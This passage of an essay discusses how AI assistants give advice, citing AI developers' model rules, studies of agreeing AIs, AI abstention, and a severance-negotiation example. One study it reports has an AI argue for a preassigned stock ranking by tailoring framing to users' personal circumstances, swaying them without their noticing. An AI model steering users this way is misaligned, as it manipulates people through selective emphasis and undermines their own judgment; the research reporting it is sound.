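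In an earlier edition, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to provide information on legal, medical and financial matters "without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give. In its examples, a model broke this rule if it flatly refused to say whether a user should buy a certain stock, but it could offer to set out the case for and against. If a user felt dizzy on standing up, the model could describe the typical cause and mention others, but it could not simply reply, "You have orthostatic hypotension." A bare "Ask for 14 weeks" would probably have been unacceptable too, although developers could change the default for their own products.

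OpenAI limits its models' influence for partly political reasons. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company values human autonomy, and that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up judging moral questions for everyone.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out rules for its general-purpose models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. But it also wants frank advice and objects to giving vague answers to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". A range can be such an answer. If the assistant has good grounds for thinking that eight weeks is a poor offer, it should say so rather than just list what various people have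 accepted.

Both companies' rules therefore allow a recommendation, as long as it doesn't conceal uncertainty or take the decision away from the user. These rules are aims and don't show how the models behave in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### When several AIs agree

A user who doubts one assistant can ask others, and some tools already send the same question to several models. The replies can look like a range of independent opinions.

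In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use advice from one or several AIs. In their main study, 260 people in Japan each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered alone, saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone.

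Three AIs were more helpful than a single AI on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Three AIs and one AI did not differ significantly on the reoffending task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

How much the AIs agreed affected people's decisions much more than how many there were. The table covers people who saw three AIs and whose first answer differed from the majority's.

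| Task | Switched to the majority's answer, all three agreeing | Switched, AIs split 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, all three agreeing | Kept a right answer, AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People gave up a correct answer about an income about 80% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and about 40% of the time when only two were. A single dissenting AI therefore made it much easier for people to keep their own view, but it also made them less likely to accept a correction. People who had been wrong switched 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, and 46% of the time when only two were.

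These figures don't prove that people were merely giving in to pressure, because it is often reasonable to trust agreement. The researchers also did not assign agreement at random. The AIs tended to agree and split on different cases, and some of the cases they agreed on may have been easier. Some participants did describe pressure, though. One wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along."

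The value of agreement depends on whether the advisers make independent errors. If three advisers are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in only 2.7% of cases. If they are copies, the figure is 30%. The AIs in the experiment fell in between, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases. Commercial assistants also learn from overlapping text, so if three of them tell the manager to expect two weeks' pay for each year of service, they may all be repeating the same rule of thumb.

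Advice from five AIs improved people's accuracy when four agreed but made no significant difference when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion caused by so much disagreement. A majority of one is also weak evidence, so people may have had little to gain from following it.

### An assistant that sometimes declines to advise

An assistant with no records could also decline to give a range. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to an AI that advises only some of the time. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised them on every decision, while others had one that gave no advice on some decisions, and they knew it was selective. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

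People who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while those who rated it low tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's view with their own, and that each abstention gives them a rest. Confident people also accepted less advice over time when the AI always gave it, and abstention slowed that decline.

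The experiment measured how willing people were to accept advice, but not how well they could catch mistakes, because the AI's advice was always sound. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain. A real assistant should abstain when it is likely to be wrong, which would make the advice it does give more reliable. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment, people also gave advice more weight when they saw it only some of the time, but the study did not separate confident users from unsure ones.

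The manager has probably never negotiated severance, so she may be in the group that responds badly to silence. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which refusals frustrated users. The assistant can avoid refusing by withholding only what it can't support. It could say that it has found no comparable agreements, and still explain which terms people usually negotiate and what she would give up by signing.

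### Advice that fits the user

An assistant can adapt its advice to the reader, unlike a sentencing chart. In June 2026, for example, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" to personalise its replies (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026, *Annie, Are You Okay?*).

In one study, 240 people ranked three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and ranked them again. The stocks were about equally attractive, and each came with an argument for buying it and one against. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance without regard to the participant's own choice. For half the participants, the AI adapted its style to their personality. Independently of that, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the values and personal circumstances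 of half the participants. Neither adaptation changed the recommendation or the evidence.

Only the tailored arguments reliably changed decisions. 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking with them, compared with 35.0% without. Tailored arguments also roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 3.4 times. People who got them did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. They felt more influenced, but were swayed anyway. Exploratory results suggest that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

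No ranking was correct, so the extra movement doesn't show better judgment. It doesn't prove that people judged badly either, because an investor's circumstances can be a good reason to prefer one stock to another. But the AI could probably have used the same circumstances to argue for any of the six rankings, which is worrying. OpenAI's 2025 rules listed "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might steer a user towards an agenda of its own, and the AI in this experiment had a fixed conclusion to argue for.

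The same thing could happen with severance. If the assistant remembers that the manager has a mortgage, it could say that she needs security and should accept the eight weeks, or equally that she needs a larger cushion and should hold out for 16. The mortgage matters to her decision, but she can only judge the argument if she can see how the assistant used it. Rahman and colleagues recommend making the use of personal information visible and letting users control it. The new Model Spec seems to take the opposite approach, at least in Mowshowitz's summary, where the model should work such information in "silently or naturally" when possible.

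### Three answers about severance

Suppose the assistant can search a collection of severance agreements and finds 20 for managers with six to ten years' service (all figures here are invented). It could use them in three ways.

It could give a single figure: "Ask for 14 weeks."

The assistant could give a sourced range. The 20 managers received between 4 and 30 weeks' pay, with a median of 12, and the middle half received 8 to 16. It links to each agreement and lists the main differences from her case. Thirteen of the managers worked for much larger companies, where the median was 14 weeks, compared with 10 at the seven smaller companies. Three of the four managers who received more than 16 weeks had threatened to sue for discrimination, and she has no such claim. The collection leaves out anyone who received nothing and records what people finally got rather than what they first requested.

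Alternatively, the assistant could give the same range, then recommend a number and explain why: "I would ask for 14 weeks. Your agreement bans you from working for a competitor, and the two smaller companies that imposed a similar ban paid 12 and 16 weeks. Asking for 14 also leaves you room to settle for less."

| Answer | What she can check | What she still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | Whether 14 weeks sounds plausible beside the offer of 8 | Where the figure came from |
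| Sourced range | Whether the agreements exist, what they paid and how closely they match her case | Whether they are typical of agreements that nobody published |
| Sourced range and recommendation | All of that, and whether the reason applies to her and fits the cases | Whether they are typical, and how her employer will react |

If the assistant gives her a single figure, she could ask for a reason, but it might produce a plausible one unrelated to the 20 agreements. With the range, she can see that 14 of the 20 managers got more than she was offered, and that the gap is smaller among companies like hers. She still has to use those payments to decide what to ask for first, which is difficult for someone who has never negotiated an agreement like this.

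The recommendation does that for her, which is the main reason to include it, and its stated reason gives her something specific to test. She may notice that it depends on only two agreements. She may open them and find that one of the bans lasted two years, not six months, which would make 16 weeks a poor guide to her own claim. Or she may not want to work for a competitor, so the ban matters little to her and she would rather accept it in return for a quick settlement. The assistant could have asked whether she wanted to work for a competitor before recommending anything.

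If the search had found no agreements, the assistant could still offer an estimate, provided it made clear that it was guessing: "I found no comparable cases. My rough guess is 10 to 16 weeks, but I can't tell you how often people get that." It could also suggest asking former colleagues what they received, or consulting an employment lawyer who has dealt with the company.
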